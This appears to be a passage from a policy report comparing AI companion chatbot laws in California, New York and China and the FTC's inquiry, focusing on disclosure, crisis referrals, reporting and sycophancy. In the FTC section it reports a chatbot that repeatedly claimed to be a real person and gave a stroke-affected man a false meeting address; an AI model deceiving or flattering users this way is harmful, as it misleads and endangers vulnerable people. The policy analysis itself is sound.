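New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. Both apply regardless of the number of users, so they cover small companion apps that the DETOUR bill would not have covered.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, because it has all three abilities and people do not use it only for work.

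*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines AI companions more narrowly. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is exempt even if many people confide in it.

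| Requirement | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | To every user, at the start of a conversation but at most once a day |
| Reminders in long conversations | Every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break | Every three hours for everyone, without advice to take a break |
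| Response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect them, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Regular reports | Yearly from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people injured by a violation | Action by the attorney general |

In California, an injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to suicide prevention. That is about $5.5 million a year, which could ruin a small app but would be minor for Meta or OpenAI. When New York's law took effect, Attorney General Letitia James said she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe AI products (WSHU, 2025).

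Neither law would penalize a company for a chatbot that makes people slightly sadder or lonelier. A company can comply by giving the required notices and referring people in crisis to a hotline, however flattering its chatbot is.

The notices may not do much about flattery either. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling sycophantic advice as AI made no significant difference. Han Kun Law (2026), a Chinese law firm writing about a similar requirement in China, expects people to be much less likely to become emotionally dependent when they know they are dealing with a machine. Notices are useful against deception, but most people who grow attached to ChatGPT already know it is a machine. The EU AI Act's disclosure duty starts on 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

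### What California's reports will contain

Of the two states, only California requires companies to report data. Each year, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from these reports. The first reports are due only after 1 July 2027, so they can't yet be used to judge how well the law is working.

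The count of referrals will be hard to interpret. SB 243 limits the reports to the listed information, which does not include the number of users. If one company made 100,000 referrals among 10 million users and another made 50,000 among 1 million, the first would look worse, even though the second made five times as many referrals per user. A company could also report more referrals because its software had become better at detecting distress, or because the same people had received several referrals each.

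SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", meaning thoughts of suicide. As Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out, the law doesn't specify the methods. It also doesn't list the measurements among the things companies must report.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. It would also have required regular outside audits, with published summaries. These audits could have checked whether a fall in referrals meant that fewer users were in distress or that the software was failing to detect them.

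### China's rules on emotional dependence

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares an early draft of China's rules with the two American laws. In Xin's reading, the American laws let people decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people.

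Five Chinese government departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They exclude work assistants, customer service, education and similar services, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

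Article 8 forbids services from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. No other provision in these laws comes as close to banning sycophancy. In the full text, as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rule seems to require both dependence and damage to relationships, so flattery alone would not break it. But a regulator would not have to show that the user made a bad decision. The effect Ibrahim and colleagues found on people's satisfaction with their friends would therefore be relevant in China, though it would not prove dependence.

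Article 10 also prohibits companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that aimed only for high ratings could say it had none of these goals, even if its service made users dependent.

Companies must respond when they notice certain problems:

- If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help.
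- If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user seems overly dependent, the company must give a prominent reminder that the answers come from AI.
- Anyone who uses the service continuously must get a reminder about time after every two hours.

The rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and require a parent's or guardian's consent before children under 14 use other services of this kind.

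### What changed between the Chinese draft and the final text

China's draft rules, published in December 2025, would have required companies to assess each user's emotions and dependence while protecting privacy (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). The final text drops that explicit duty. Companies must still be able to warn of excessive dependence and protect mental health, so they will need some way to detect problems.

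One good reason for the change is that software that continuously judges how each user feels collects very sensitive information, which a company could use to work out when someone is easiest to influence. Another is that the software would not have shown whether the chatbot had made anyone sad. A company could learn that from an experiment with a short voluntary survey.

The final text also drops the draft's requirement for a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raises suicide. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text omits the draft's ban on imitating an older user's relatives as well.

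It is still unclear how much the rules affect general chatbots. While the draft was under discussion, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed that the rules apply to a conversation with any two of three signs of emotional interaction: the system is recognizing emotions, its answers depend on what it recognizes, and it has a structured empathetic style. That test might not cover a chatbot that simply agrees with everything, because it can flatter people without recognizing how they feel.

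### Security assessments at 100,000 users

A Chinese company must carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator before it launches a companion service or adds related functions. It must also do so when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The DSA's threshold of 45 million is 450 times that monthly figure.

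The assessment must cover, among other subjects, the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, how the company handles emergencies, and complaints. It doesn't have to include an estimate of how the service affects users' mood or loneliness, and the company doesn't have to publish the assessment. Regulators review the reports on paper every year and can inspect a company that has failed to do an assessment.

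A new version with a warmer or more flattering tone might not trigger an assessment, because the company could say that it had only adjusted the existing model, much as a platform under the DSA could say that it had only adjusted its ranking. Article 10 requires safety measures for upgrades too, but lets the company choose them. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) call for adding a risk test at an earlier stage. They also want the special protections to take account of users' mental state, since someone with severe depression may need more protection than a healthy older person.

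Separate Chinese rules of March 2026 come closer to the review boards that Calo proposed. Latham & Watkins report that organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review. This duty applies to universities and also to companies, which the American Common Rule mostly does not cover. How well it protects people will depend on which products count as high-risk and how freely the experts can object.

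The fines for breaking the companion rules are small. They start at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for serious cases or for refusing to correct a problem, and reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if people's lives or health are harmed. A large company would worry more about the regulators' power to stop new registrations or close the service. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it, which gives small developers a strong reason to comply.

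### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, including what they measure, about chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders. The FTC can use such orders for broad studies without taking enforcement action against a particular company (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

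The FTC resolution behind the inquiry covers how companies "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment". If the answers became public, they could show whether any of the seven companies had compared the moods of people using different versions of a chatbot, and what the company did with the results. The inquiry can't require a company to run such a test.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by December 2026. That is not unusual, since its similar study of social media and video services took almost four years. In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked it to examine the effects on older people too. They described a man whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. A chatbot had repeatedly assured him it was a real person and given him a false address where they could meet.

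### Whether anyone must measure users' feelings

None of these laws clearly requires a company to find out how its product affects the average user's feelings.

| Rules | Before release | After release | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU manipulation ban | No | No | Take measures against foreseeable serious harm |
| EU code of practice | No | No | Assess whether a model could manipulate people |
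| California's SB 243 | No | Only thoughts of suicide | Report the number of crisis referrals |
| New York's law | No | No | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users |
| China's companion rules | No | No | Respond to extreme emotions and dependence, and assess security |

A chatbot could pass every crisis check and still make millions of people a little lonelier, and nobody would be required to look for the effect. The emphasis on crises is understandable, because a suicide is far worse than a slight fall in mood, and a company can refer someone to a hotline without knowing what caused their distress.

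The EU's ban gives companies mixed incentives to test their systems for harm. Testing before release helps a developer show that it tried to prevent harm. But a test that finds serious harm also makes that harm foreseeable, which strengthens the case against releasing the product unchanged. A cautious company would fix the problem and keep the evidence. But the ban does not explicitly require testing, so a less cautious company might prefer not to do it.

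Most companies could test how their systems affect mood using only users who agree to take part. A service at China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users would need about 8,700 participants, or fewer than one user in eleven, to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations (SD), about the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take about 78,000 participants, which is unrealistic.
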